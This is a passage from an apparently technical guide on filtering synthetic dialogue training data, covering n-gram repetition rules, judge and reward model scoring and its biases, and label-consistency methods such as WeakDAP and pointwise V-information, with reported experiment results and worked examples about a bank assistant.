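The same measures can also detect overlap between training and test data. If a training dialogue closely matches a test conversation, the student may score well by remembering it. Banerjee and colleagues found no common 5-grams between their generated data and the test data under their filter's settings.

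### Counting phrases across the whole pool

These measures can miss stock openings, because the dialogues that share one may have little else in common. To find them, developers count how often each phrase occurs across the pool.

*Flipping the Dialogue* counted 7-grams in the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and inspected the most frequent ones by hand. One prompt template appeared in 81,196 conversations. The later *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) applied a 7-gram rule to a larger collection of real conversations, after removing exact duplicates and those not in English. The rule cut 1,016,665 conversations to 247,830. Real users paste in templates and run scripts, so generated dialogues may repeat in other ways.

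Banerjee and colleagues discarded a generated conversation if it contained any 5-gram that occurred in more than 5% of all the conversations, or any 5-gram that occurred more than twice within that conversation. The rule removed few of the forum posts they generated for a separate summarisation task, but the rule and length matching together account for most of the helpfulness conversations lost in filtering. Dropping another 754 helpfulness conversations with tied preference votes left 105,128, just under half of the candidates.

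The paper prints one conversation that passed and one that failed. In the first, a user asks whether the benefits of digital platforms outweigh the drawbacks. In the second, a user brings up politics and asks for the assistant's view of Donald Trump's administration. Both conversations contain the phrases "been thinking a lot" and "What are your thoughts on", so some other phrase must have triggered the rule. The paper doesn't identify it. One candidate is the assistant's opening in the second conversation, "I'd be happy to help with that!", which the first lacks.

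So the rule did not remove the stock opening from the data. It leaves a phrase that occurs in 4.9% of conversations in place, but removes every conversation containing a phrase that occurs in 5.1%, whereas ordinary duplicate removal keeps one copy.

A 5% cutoff can distort the mix of dialogues. If 600 of the bank's 10,000 dialogues (6%) contain the words "I want to make a complaint", the rule removes all 600, which is 30% of the 2,000 complaints. If another phrase occurs in 480 other dialogues (4.8%), the rule keeps them all. But those 480 then make up 5.1% of the remaining 9,400, so running the same rule again would remove them too.

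The rule would do even worse on the assistant's messages. Bank staff have to ask the same security questions every time, and a 5-gram from one of those questions might occur in most of the pool. Counting phrases only in the customers' opening messages avoids this. Recording why each dialogue failed, as *CuratorKIT* does for every item it rejects, also lets the developer read the flagged phrases before deleting anything.

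### Whether the student improves

Banerjee and colleagues trained three models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on samples of the filtered conversations that cost between $100 and $1,000. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred reply to each conversation, then used preference training to make that reply more likely relative to a rejected one. A judge model compared the trained models' replies to 2,048 held-out prompts with reference replies.

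After the early gains, Llama and Qwen levelled off. Olmo fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 tier, while the share of its replies that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Human data took much more spending to help. $1,000 bought only 769 human-labelled examples, and students trained on them stayed close to where they started. With $13,000 of human data, Llama and Qwen beat their best results from generated data, but Olmo did not.

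Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the students stopped improving because one small model wrote all the conversations and one judge labelled them, so each new example added less. If so, rule-based filtering did not remove the cause, since every student trained on data that had already passed the rules.

The researchers also measured diversity before and after the 5-gram rule, as the ratio of unique 5-grams to all 5-grams. The ratio rose, but this is weak evidence of greater diversity because the rule deletes conversations with common 5-grams. The ratio also tends to rise when a dataset shrinks, even if the deletions are random. The researchers trained no student on the unfiltered conversations or on a matched random subset, so they did not isolate the filter's effect on the student.

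An older experiment did compare student models trained with and without the filters. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable and Diverse Data Augmentation with Large Language Model*, had LLaMA 7B summarise 100 human conversations, write new summaries and turn each new summary into a dialogue. They kept a new summary only if its ROUGE-L score against the earlier ones was below 0.35. They accepted a new dialogue if its five highest cosine similarities to the existing dialogues averaged below 0.8.

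They then trained a small dialogue model, BART-large, on 1,000 generated dialogues. Its replies scored 12.96 on ROUGE-L against the real human replies with both filters and 11.04 with neither. Removing either filter alone also lowered the score. Each method supplied 1,000 dialogues, so the amount of training data probably doesn't explain the gap. But the filters also required minimum lengths and summaries that named both speakers, so the gain may not come from removing repetition.

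In the same experiment, the filtered data had fewer distinct words and word pairs for its size than the unfiltered data, but its dialogues' embeddings were more widely spread. The unfiltered text was also less fluent. Garbled text contains unusual word combinations, which may explain the unfiltered data's higher n-gram diversity. A developer who judges a filter only by n-gram diversity could prefer garbled dialogues.

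Li and colleagues tested rules on their own, as a baseline for their selection method. They looked only at the assistant's turns and discarded dialogues with too many short replies, too much repetition or too small a vocabulary. They ranked the rest by

s = 0.45 (1 − r_short) + 0.35 (1 − r_rep) + 0.20 r_lex

and trained on the top 10,000. Here r_short is the share of replies that are very short. r_rep averages the share of n-grams that are repeats and the share of sentences that are repeats. r_lex is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which usually falls as a dialogue gets longer, so this term favours short dialogues.

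Ranking dialogues with rules did no better than picking 10,000 at random from the Baize conversations, which ChatGPT wrote. Across 12 measures, with Llama 3 8B as the student, the rules had an average rank of 7.00 among ten methods and random selection had 6.92, where lower is better. With Qwen3 8B, the ranks were 5.67 and 5.58. The Llama model with no extra training ranked 5.00, ahead of both. On a set of banking conversations, the rules did slightly better than random selection, and a judge model scored them 6.58 against 6.42 on held-out banking dialogues. These results test rules only as a way to rank dialogues, so they don't show that a developer can skip basic format checks.

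### What rules catch and what they miss

Rules are reliable when the fault is visible in the text. A well-written check will almost always catch a missing speaker tag, a reply that repeats one sentence 40 times or a paragraph in the wrong language, and the developer can see why each dialogue failed.

These rules miss errors in meaning. In the earlier example, the assistant promises a new card in five working days and later says that it will arrive tomorrow. That dialogue passes every check described above if the speakers alternate, the length is normal, nobody is rude and no phrase occurs too often. The dialogues with the invented £84 payment and the wrong "stolen card" label could also pass.

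Finding these faults requires a reader, such as a person or a judge model. Even then, contradictions are hard to remove. Li and colleagues report that their full method, which uses a language model to score whole conversations, did not substantially reduce them.

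## Scoring dialogues with a judge model or a reward model

Having people look for errors of meaning is slow and expensive, so developers usually use a judge model or a reward model instead. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two language models grade 2,000 answers for $77.81. They estimated that paying three people to grade each answer would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

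### Building a judge filter

The developer first writes the criteria, because if the prompt contains only a rating scale from 1 to 10, the meaning of a 7 is undefined. For the bank, the criteria might be whether each reply deals with the customer's latest message, whether the assistant contradicts itself, and whether it mentions a payment or balance that nobody supplied.

In *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) generate private chats in Chinese and break each scoring criterion into yes-or-no checks. For consistency, a judge model makes five checks, such as whether a speaker repeats a question or treats an old memory as a current event. The score is the share of checks that the chat passes.

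Giving a judge model written criteria may do little on its own. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judge models on 400 pairs of replies that people had already compared. Adding a five-part rubric changed the models' agreement with people by −1.0 to +2.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Asking for step-by-step analysis before the verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 58.0% to 65.2%. Combining the rubric, the analysis and a second judgment with the replies in swapped order raised it to 69.5%. The same combination raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement from 63.5% to 71.0%, the best result in the test, but made no significant difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

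The next choice is the scale. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) used five points, where 1 means an irrelevant answer and 5 means one that deals with the request without padding, vagueness or repetition. A finer scale isn't necessarily more precise. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. The two models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, and by more than half a point for 28% of answers, so a filter that keeps answers scored 8.25 and discards those scored 8.0 is mostly acting on noise.

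Asking for several votes reduces the noise. A judge's score combines real quality *q* and bias *b*, and each vote *v* also adds a random error:

s_v = q + b + e_v,

where e_v has a standard deviation of σ. If the errors are independent, the average of *n* votes has an error of σ/√n, so four votes halve the noise. The bias *b* stays the same however many votes the developer buys, unless the votes come from models with different biases.

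The developer also has to combine the scores for different criteria. Okochi, Sim and Okada (2026) average them in *Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs*. They built Japanese training data for two open models, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote requests based on a list of mostly financial topics and extended them into multi-turn conversations by playing both sides. It then scored the conversations on several criteria, and the team dropped those with a low average. Together with questions from public maths and instruction datasets, this produced 1.44 million examples.

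The gpt-oss-20b model trained on this data scored 8.43 on a multi-turn finance benchmark, compared with 7.88 for OpenAI's official version, and 69.6 on a set of financial tests, compared with 66.9. Qwen3-14B trained on the same data scored higher than its official version on the multi-turn benchmark (8.42 vs. 8.10) but slightly lower on the tests (70.7 vs. 71.0). Okochi and colleagues did not train a model on the unfiltered conversations, so the effect of the judge's filtering is unknown.

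An average score can hide a serious fault. The bank dialogue with the invented £84 payment might score 5 for relevance, 5 for tone, 5 for form and 1 for factual support, which averages 4.0 and passes a threshold of 4. Song and colleagues avoid this by rejecting any dialogue that has a fault on their list of fatal faults, whatever its other scores.

### Setting the threshold against human ratings

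The developer should set the threshold by comparing the judge's scores with human ratings. In an invented example, the bank's staff read 200 generated dialogues without seeing the scores and find 140 of them acceptable. The developer then tries three rules on the same 200.

| Rule | Dialogues kept | Acceptable share of those kept | Acceptable dialogues lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 200 | 70% | 0 of 140 |
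| Score of 4 or 5 | 150 | 80% | 20 of 140 |
| Score of 5 only | 80 | 87.5% | 70 of 140 |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 makes the kept set a little cleaner but discards half of the acceptable dialogues. In samples this small, the last two percentages are also uncertain by six or seven points either way, so the staff would need to read more dialogues to choose a threshold. The larger sample should include enough complaints to check separately, since a judge may work well on routine questions and badly on complaints.

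Raw agreement makes a judge look better than it is. At a threshold of 4, the judge and the staff agree on 150 of the 200 dialogues, or 75%. A filter that kept everything would agree with the staff on 70%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses the label "acceptable". For the bank's judge, p_e = 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60, so κ = 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375. For the filter that keeps everything, κ is 0.

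### Scores from a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt *x*, where people preferred *y⁺* to *y⁻*. The standard training loss is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where *r* is the model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Minimising the loss pushes the preferred response's score above the other one's.

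The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score for one prompt would leave it unchanged. A score of 6 therefore has no fixed meaning, and scores for different prompts are only loosely comparable. Scales also vary between models. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models on pairs of responses that people had compared. The two models picked the better response about equally often (80.3% and 83.0%). But the average gap between the better and worse responses was 4.36 on one model's scale and 9.15 on the other's, so a threshold tuned for one would be wrong for the other.

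Filtering by rank is safer. The developer can keep the top half of the pool, or generate several replies to the same conversation and keep the highest-scoring one. The second method better matches how reward models are trained, because it compares only responses to the same prompt.

A reward model normally scores one reply given everything before it, so a dialogue with five assistant replies gets five scores. Averaging them lets four good replies make up for a bad one, while taking the lowest score does not. Djuhera and colleagues used their reward model only on single-turn responses.

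A reward model takes less compute than a judge that writes out its reasoning, but it is harder to adapt to a new rule. For example, a bank that never wants its assistant to read out a full card number can add that rule to a judge's prompt, but would have to retrain a reward model. A reward model's single score also doesn't explain why a dialogue failed.

### Training with and without the judge

Patel and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that compare student models trained with and without a judge filter. They used single instruction-answer pairs for pretraining, so their results are only indirect evidence about dialogues.

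They turned about 18 million real user queries into templates, such as "what effects does [a condition] have?" They matched the templates to web pages, and a small model filled in the blanks and answered, mostly by copying passages from the page. Flow Judge, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, scored each query-answer pair, and they kept the pairs that scored 4 or 5. They then trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data made from two collections of web pages.

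Every model they compared on a collection was trained on the same number of tokens. The team sampled pairs at random to reach that number, so the data selected without the judge is close to a matched random subset.

| Source pages | Test | Without judge | With judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPT, 23 billion tokens | MixEval standard (%) | 30.1 | 31.7 |
| IPT | MixEval hard (%) | 20.2 | 19.2 |
| IPT | MT-Bench-101 (out of 10) | 2.6 | 2.8 |
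| Nemotron-CC, 300 billion tokens | MixEval standard (%) | 33.3 | 33.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | MixEval hard (%) | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| Nemotron-CC | MT-Bench-101 (out of 10) | 3.6 | 3.9 |

MixEval takes questions from academic tests and has a language model check the answers against reference answers. The judge filter raised one of the four MixEval scores, left one unchanged and lowered two. The hard version has 1,000 questions, so a score near 20% has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, and the one-point drop on IPT may be chance. The standard version has 4,000 questions, and the 1.6-point gain there could also be chance.

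The filter raised scores for both collections on MT-Bench-101, a test in which a language model grades open-ended replies without a reference answer. Patel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo compare the students' replies directly. The student trained with the judge won 61.4% of comparisons against the student trained without it on Nemotron-CC, but 46.5% on IPT. On both collections, adding the judge raised the student's win rate against models trained on other kinds of data.

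Patel and colleagues conclude that judging improves performance overall. The gains appear mainly where another language model grades open-ended replies, so they may partly reflect preferences that language models share. The judge also removed answers that the web page did not support and badly filled templates, some of which fixed rules might have caught. Filtering mattered much less than how the data was generated. On IPT, training on the unfiltered pairs instead of the original pages raised the standard MixEval score from 17.8 to 30.1, and the judge added another 1.6 points.

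### When a model grades its own output

Okochi and colleagues used one model as both generator and judge, which is convenient because the model is already running. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) tried the same approach in *MIND* but gave it up. They had Llama 3 70B rewrite passages from maths web pages as conversations, for example between a teacher and a student, and used the results in pretraining. The same model then rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on whether it was correct, stayed faithful to the passage, preserved the passage's information and added new knowledge. They planned to keep conversations with an average of at least 3. In a sample of 140,000, about 96% counted as high quality, so the filter would have removed very little.

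The team also rated 20 conversations by hand. Human and model ratings agreed well on correctness (a rank correlation of 0.82), but the overall scores were almost unrelated (0.03). People marked conversations down for losing information from the passage, while the model's scores often didn't reflect small losses. The model also gave high scores for new knowledge to conversations that included hard-to-verify outside claims, which a filter ought to penalise. The team settled for a length rule and discarded conversations under 50 tokens, which is very short for a passage of up to 500 tokens.

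With only twenty conversations, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.5. The experiment also can't show whether the 96% came from Llama scoring its own conversations too highly or from Llama scoring everything highly.

Yang and colleagues designed a test to separate them. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 single-turn requests and had the two outside judges score them. They treated two answers to the same request as equally good if their scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each model then chose between its own answer and an equally good one from another model, in both orders. The self-preference bias is how often a model chose its own answer both times, minus how often it chose one particular answer both times when neither was its own.

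Eight models favoured their own answers and nine disfavoured them. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19.3% of the time, against 42.2%. Stronger models were not reliably fairer, and two versions of DeepSeek-V3 differed widely in bias (+0.02 and +0.23). A developer can't predict the direction of a model's bias from its reputation or from its predecessor's bias.

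The effect of a judge's bias toward its own dialogues depends on where the pool came from. If the judge wrote every dialogue and adds half a point to each score, a fixed threshold becomes more lenient, but a rule that keeps the top half still keeps the same dialogues. The bias matters more in a mixed pool. Suppose two models each wrote 5,000 equally good dialogues for the bank, and one of them, acting as the judge, passes 70% of its own and 50% of the other's. Its own dialogues then make up 3,500 of the 6,000 kept, or 58%.

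Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by 31.5% on average by having the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority. This requires pairs, so it suits a developer who generates two dialogues for each scenario. Using a judge from a different company than the generator is simpler. Neither method removes every unwanted effect, because a student model can acquire its generator's traits even from data that looks unrelated to them, as Cloud and colleagues found in 2025.

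### Length and formatting

Formatting affected most of the judges Soumik tested more than length or order did. Each judge compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which chatbots use for headings, bold text and bullet points. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge chose markdown minus the share where it chose prose. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

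Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while the four judge models with the strongest bias chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. The human figure is imprecise because it comes from only two people, but the gap is large.

Length bias depends on the judge. Soumik had a model pad answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. Llama 3.3 70B and the two Gemini models preferred the padded versions, with bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones (−0.12). When Soumik instead cut off the end of an answer, all five judges chose the full version at least 88% of the time.

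A preference for longer conversations can sometimes help. Akter and colleagues built a training set from the longest of seven conversations generated from each passage. A student model trained on this data scored 25.8 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 13.5 to 24.7 for models trained on a single style of conversation. But the styles with longer conversations on average did not give better results.

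A stricter threshold increases the effect of a judge's bias on the kept set. Suppose half the bank's dialogues use bullet points and headings, and real quality in both halves is normally distributed with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge adds half a point for formatting. A threshold of 4 passes 50% of the formatted dialogues and 31% of the plain ones, so formatted dialogues make up 62% of the kept set. A threshold of 5 passes 16% and 7%, and the formatted share rises to 70%. The student would then learn to use headings and lists even for simple questions such as "Is my card frozen?"

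Zhou and colleagues tested 18 judges and reward models for 12 biases. They took pairs of responses in which people had preferred one, added a superficially appealing feature to the worse response, such as extra length, confident wording or an invented citation, and removed that feature from the better one. A stronger model then checked that the better response was still better. They measured the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong.

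| Model | Type | Length | Formatting | Nine biases or more, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted judge | 11.2% | 22.1% | 10.2% |
| o4-mini | Prompted judge | 30.5% | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted judge | 41.2% | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| Prometheus 7B v2.0 | Judge fine-tuned for grading | 51.2% | 53.2% | 42.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Reward model | 15.5% | 20.4% | 11.4% |
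| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 38.2% | 35.2% | 23.3% |

The combined figures for judges and reward models are not strictly comparable because they cover 12 biases for judges and nine for reward models. The last two reward models in the table were about equally accurate on the original pairs (83.0% and 83.1%), but the second reversed twice as many correct verdicts. A check against human ratings can therefore miss a bias if the sample contains few dialogues where the cue conflicts with quality.

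Zhou and colleagues found that some reward models' verdicts also changed when they added a statement of identity, such as "I am a woman" or "I am black", to the start of the better response. For one reward model, the sentences about race reversed 55.0% of the correct verdicts. This may overstate the problem, since an irrelevant opening remark arguably makes an assistant's reply worse. But many developers put personas into their generated dialogues, and filtering with such a reward model could remove the dialogues where speakers describe themselves.

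Developers can measure a bias in their own judge by repeating these experiments on a small scale. They take 100 dialogues, make a second version of each that differs only in formatting or padding, and score both. The average difference in score estimates *b*. They can also compare kept and discarded dialogues on assistant tokens, use of lists, generator and type of request. If they find a formatting bias, they can strip the markdown before scoring, as Soumik recommends. Step-by-step analysis helped less, reducing the formatting bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. No method in Soumik's tests reduced length bias across all the judges.

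### Repairing rejected dialogues

A judge that explains its scores can help fix dialogues as well as remove them. Song and colleagues accept a generated chat only if it passes every check on the conversation as a whole, averages more than 0.9 on the checks of individual messages, and has no fatal fault, such as a speaker revealing that it is an AI or claiming to send a photo in a text-only chat.

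Rules this strict reject many good dialogues. A dialogue that has a 98% chance of passing each of 20 independent checks passes all of them only 67% of the time. If the 2% failure rate were entirely judge error, the filter would discard a third of a pool of flawless dialogues.

Song and colleagues save a record of each rejected chat, with the failed checks, the text that failed, the messages around it, the judge's reasons and a suggested repair. They use these records to repair some chats, which join the training data if they pass a second round of checks. They also use the records to improve the generator's instruction files, which cover messaging style, how topics develop and how a person would reply. The system assigns each recent failure to one of these files, and a language model rewrites the file with the most failures for the next round of generation.

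Suppose 40 of the bank's last 60 rejected dialogues mention payments that were not in the account facts given to the generator. Rewriting the instructions on these facts might stop it from inventing payments, whereas filtering alone would discard such dialogues in every batch.

Song and colleagues got 16,436 training examples from the accepted and repaired chats, each containing one decision about what to send and when. They tested the student models on 100 new chats and measured the share of valid chats that passed every check. Fine-tuning on this data raised the share from 0% to 13% for a model with 9 billion parameters, but only from 16% to 19% for one with 27 billion. Reinforcement learning with rewards based on the judge's scores then raised the larger model's share to 39%.

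The same judge model and checks produced the training data, the rewards and the test scores, so the students may partly have learned what that judge scores highly. Song and colleagues did not train a model without the filter or without the repaired chats, so the results can't show whether either one helped. They also warn that overly strict filtering may reduce diversity and that the rewritten instructions may be overfitted to quirks of the benchmark.

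Repairing and rechecking dialogues repeatedly can also let more bad ones through. If a judge wrongly passes 20% of bad dialogues, its errors are independent, and every repair fails, then 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the bad dialogues will have passed after three checks. The developer can limit the number of attempts, use a different judge for the final check, and have people read a sample of the repaired dialogues separately from those that passed the first time.

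## Checking that a dialogue matches its label, persona or source

Developers usually generate each dialogue from a specification, such as an intent label, a persona, a document or a call that the assistant should make to outside software. A filter can check whether the dialogue matches that specification. This question is narrower than whether the dialogue is good, and it more often has a definite answer. For example, few people would label a customer's request for a higher spending limit as a report of a stolen card, though they might disagree about how engaging the conversation is.

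| Specification | Question for the filter | Usual checker |
|---|---|---|
| Intent or emotion label | Would a reader choose the same label? | A classifier trained on real examples |
| Persona | Does a speaker contradict the persona? | A language model |
| Source document | Does each factual claim follow from the document? | A language model |
| Tool call | Does the request justify this call with these values? | A program for the format, a language model for the meaning |

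A dialogue can pass and still be bad. The bank conversation with the invented £84 payment may have exactly the right intent label.

### Relabelling generated turns

An early filter of this kind is WeakDAP, the method that continues real conversations. Chen, Papangelis and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Data Augmentation Through Prompting for Dialogue Understanding*, had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, rewrite the last turn of a real conversation. The prompt named the label for the new turn, as in "Bob in a surprised mood:". The method then works in rounds:

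1. Train a classifier on the real conversations and a first batch of generated ones.
2. Generate a new batch and have the classifier predict the label of each new turn.
3. Discard a turn if the prediction differs from the label in the prompt and the classifier is confident.
4. Retrain the classifier on the real data and the surviving turns, then go back to step 2. Stop when the score has not risen by at least 0.005 for three rounds.

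Chen and colleagues measure confidence by entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the classifier gives to label *i*. With four labels, probabilities of 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 have an entropy of 0.42 bits, so the classifier is confident. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.85 bits, close to the maximum of 2. The filter discards the mismatches in the lower 80% of entropy values and keeps the rest. They reason that the classifier may be wrong about the uncertain ones, and that hard examples may be more useful for training the next classifier.

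They tested the method on three tasks. Two used DailyDialog, a set of everyday English conversations. In one, the classifier labelled the emotion of a turn. In the other, it labelled the turn's act, meaning whether the speaker was informing, questioning, directing or committing to something. The third task was to identify the intent of single Spanish requests, and a different model wrote the new messages for it. Filtering raised the emotion score with 1%, 5% and 10% of the real data. The table gives accuracy in percent for the other two tasks.

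| Task and share of real data used | Real data only | With unfiltered generated data | With WeakDAP | All the real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog acts, 1% | 78.9 | 79.2 | 79.6 | 87.5 |
| DailyDialog acts, 5% | 81.7 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 87.5 |
| DailyDialog acts, 10% | 83.9 | 83.9 | 84.2 | 87.5 |
| Spanish intents, 1% | 57.2 | 73.7 | 83.4 | 98.8 |
| Spanish intents, 5% | 84.5 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 98.8 |
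| Spanish intents, 10% | 94.2 | 97.3 | 97.9 | 98.8 |

Filtering added less than half a point on DailyDialog acts, but on Spanish intents with 1% of the data it added 9.7 points and raised macro F1 from 0.316 to 0.495. Chen and colleagues attribute the small gains on acts to the high starting score, but that can't fully explain them. With 1% of the data, filtering closed 39% of the remaining gap to the full-data score on Spanish and only 5% on DailyDialog.

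The amount of real data probably matters more. One percent of DailyDialog is about 111 conversations, averaging eight turns each, for four broad labels, while one percent of the Spanish data is about 36 messages for 12 intents. With only about three real examples per intent, a classifier learns mostly from generated messages, so wrong labels do more damage. The generated DailyDialog turns also followed several real turns, which probably kept them closer to the task.

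With 5% of the Spanish data, the filter added only 0.4 points of accuracy, but macro F1 rose from 0.641 to 0.715. The filter probably helped with rare intents, which barely affect accuracy.

The 9.7 points may not all come from filtering. WeakDAP generates new data in every round, so it has several chances to produce a good batch. Chen and colleagues also report only one score per setting, and with 36 real messages that score could vary a lot between samples.

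### Pointwise V-information

WeakDAP asks whether the classifier's top choice matches the label. Lin, Papangelis and colleagues (2023), in *Selective In-Context Data Augmentation for Intent Detection using Pointwise V-Information*, instead measure how much a message helps a model to predict its label. They train two copies of a classifier on the real data. One, written g′, sees each message *x* with its label *y*. The other, g\*, sees only the labels, with an empty string in place of the message, so it learns how common each label is. The score is

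PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g\*\[∅\](y) + log₂ g′\[x\](y),

where each *g* is the probability that the classifier gives to label *y*. The unit is bits.

If the bank has 64 equally common intents, g\* gives "stolen card" a probability of 1/64 without a message, so the first term is 6. A customer writes, "Someone took my card on the bus." The classifier g′ gives "stolen card" a probability of 1/2 and most of the rest to "lost card", so the second term is −1 and the score is 5 bits. The generator also gave the label "stolen card" to a request for a higher spending limit. For that message, g′ gives the label a probability of 1/1,024, so the score is 6 − 10 = −4 bits. A negative score means that the classifier gives the label a lower probability with the message than without it.

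Lin and colleagues keep a generated message if it scores above the average for real messages with the same intent in a validation set. For the intent "refund not showing up", the threshold was 5.79 bits. A message about a refund missing from a statement passed with 6.10. A request to cancel a return and resend the goods scored 3.97 and a question about a delayed payment scored −3.86, so both failed.

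For any one intent, the first term of PVI is constant, so setting a PVI threshold for each intent is the same as setting one on the classifier's probability. In the bank example, a threshold of 4.5 bits corresponds to a probability of 35%. The first term matters only when a developer uses one threshold for intents of different frequency. Using an average as the threshold also makes the filter strict, because some real messages must score below it.

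The team used OPT-66B, an open model, to write the messages and trained a smaller model, RoBERTa-Large, to detect intents. These results are averages over five seeds, with ten real messages per intent. All three datasets contain single messages, not dialogues.

| Training data | BANKING | HWU | CLINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real messages only | 86.1 | 84.1 | 93.6 |
| Plus all generated messages | 84.2 | 84.6 | 94.2 |
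| Plus generated messages with corrected labels | 87.1 | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Plus those above one threshold for all intents | 87.4 | 86.3 | 94.3 |
| Plus those above a threshold for each intent | 88.6 | 87.4 | 94.7 |
| Plus those below a threshold for each intent | 76.5 | 71.8 | 89.3 |

On BANKING, a set of customer questions with 77 intents, training with the unfiltered messages made the student 1.9 points worse than using no generated data, while training with the filtered ones made it 2.6 points better. The experiment has no matched random subset, but the bottom row is strong evidence that the score separates useful messages from harmful ones.

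Relabeling messages worked less well than discarding them, even though the classifier that relabeled them was trained on all the real data. A new label can't fix a message that fits no intent or restore the balance between intents. Giving each intent its own threshold worked better on average than using a single threshold, but accuracy fell for some intents, so a developer should check the results for each intent separately.

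### Labels on whole phone calls

A label on a whole conversation is harder to check, because the intent may appear in only one turn out of twenty. *From Noise to Clarity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter on BANKING and on CMCC-34, a set of Chinese phone calls to a telecoms company. The calls average 379 tokens and cover 34 intents, and the transcripts contain many speech-recognition errors. GPT-4o mini wrote 100 examples for each intent.

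Their filter trains a model to compress each example into a short list of numbers, rebuild the example from them and predict its label from the rebuilt version. A generated example has to pass two tests, both set by a few real examples of the same intent:

- Its compressed form must differ enough from a standard bell curve. Huang and colleagues treat a small difference as a sign of generic text.
- Its score for the assigned label must be within 0.2 of the average score of the real examples. A low score suggests a wrong label, and a high one suggests an example too easy to teach anything.

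The upper limit on the label score removes correctly labelled examples on purpose, so this filter does more than check labels.

The filter removed 68% of the generated BANKING messages and 80% of the generated phone calls. Huang and colleagues added either all the generated data or only the data that passed the filter to the full set of real training data. On the phone calls, a BERT classifier scored 56.5% with real data alone, 57.2% with all the generated calls added and 59.3% with only the 680 that passed. Qwen2.5 7B scored 58.7%, 59.6% and 60.7% in the same three settings. On BANKING, filtering added about 0.6 points for either model, which could be chance with a test set of 3,084 messages. Huang and colleagues trained no model on 680 randomly chosen generated calls, so some of the gain on the phone calls may come from adding fewer of them.

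A developer could use a judge model instead. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o score examples on diversity and on fit to the label. On BANKING, BERT scored 93.4% with the judge-filtered data and 93.3% when their own filter was applied to the generated data. On the phone calls, the judge-filtered data gave 58.8%, half a point less than their filter. Their headline results are higher because they also removed 5% of the real examples.

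The correct label for a call can be debatable. In one call that Huang and colleagues present as mislabelled, a customer asks how to replace a SIM card and which documents to bring. The generator labelled it "consultation on handling methods", but they say the right label is "handle replacement card". The customer only asks how replacement works, so the original label seems defensible. Before filtering on labels like these, a developer should have two people label the same sample and see how often they agree.

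### Personas and the critic loop

A persona constrains a dialogue less than a label does, because a speaker can reveal it in many ways or not at all. *Faithful Persona-based Conversational Dataset Generation with Large Language Models* (Jandaghi, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) introduces Synthetic-Persona-Chat, which contains 20,000 conversations between pairs of invented people, each with five attributes such as "I am a vegetarian". Before any conversation is generated, a model trained to detect contradictions checks the attributes against each other, so the dialogue filter doesn't have to judge conversations against personas that contradict themselves.

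A generator and a critic then work in a loop. The generator is a language model that takes five example conversations and writes several candidate conversations for a new pair of people. The critic, which is the same model with different prompts, removes candidates that contradict a persona or contain toxic text, then compares the rest two at a time on qualities such as depth. The candidate with the most votes joins the pool of examples for the next round, so the generator imitates conversations that the critic selected.

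Jandaghi and colleagues define a faithful conversation *D* by a condition on every attribute π of both speakers:

P(π | D) ≥ P(π).

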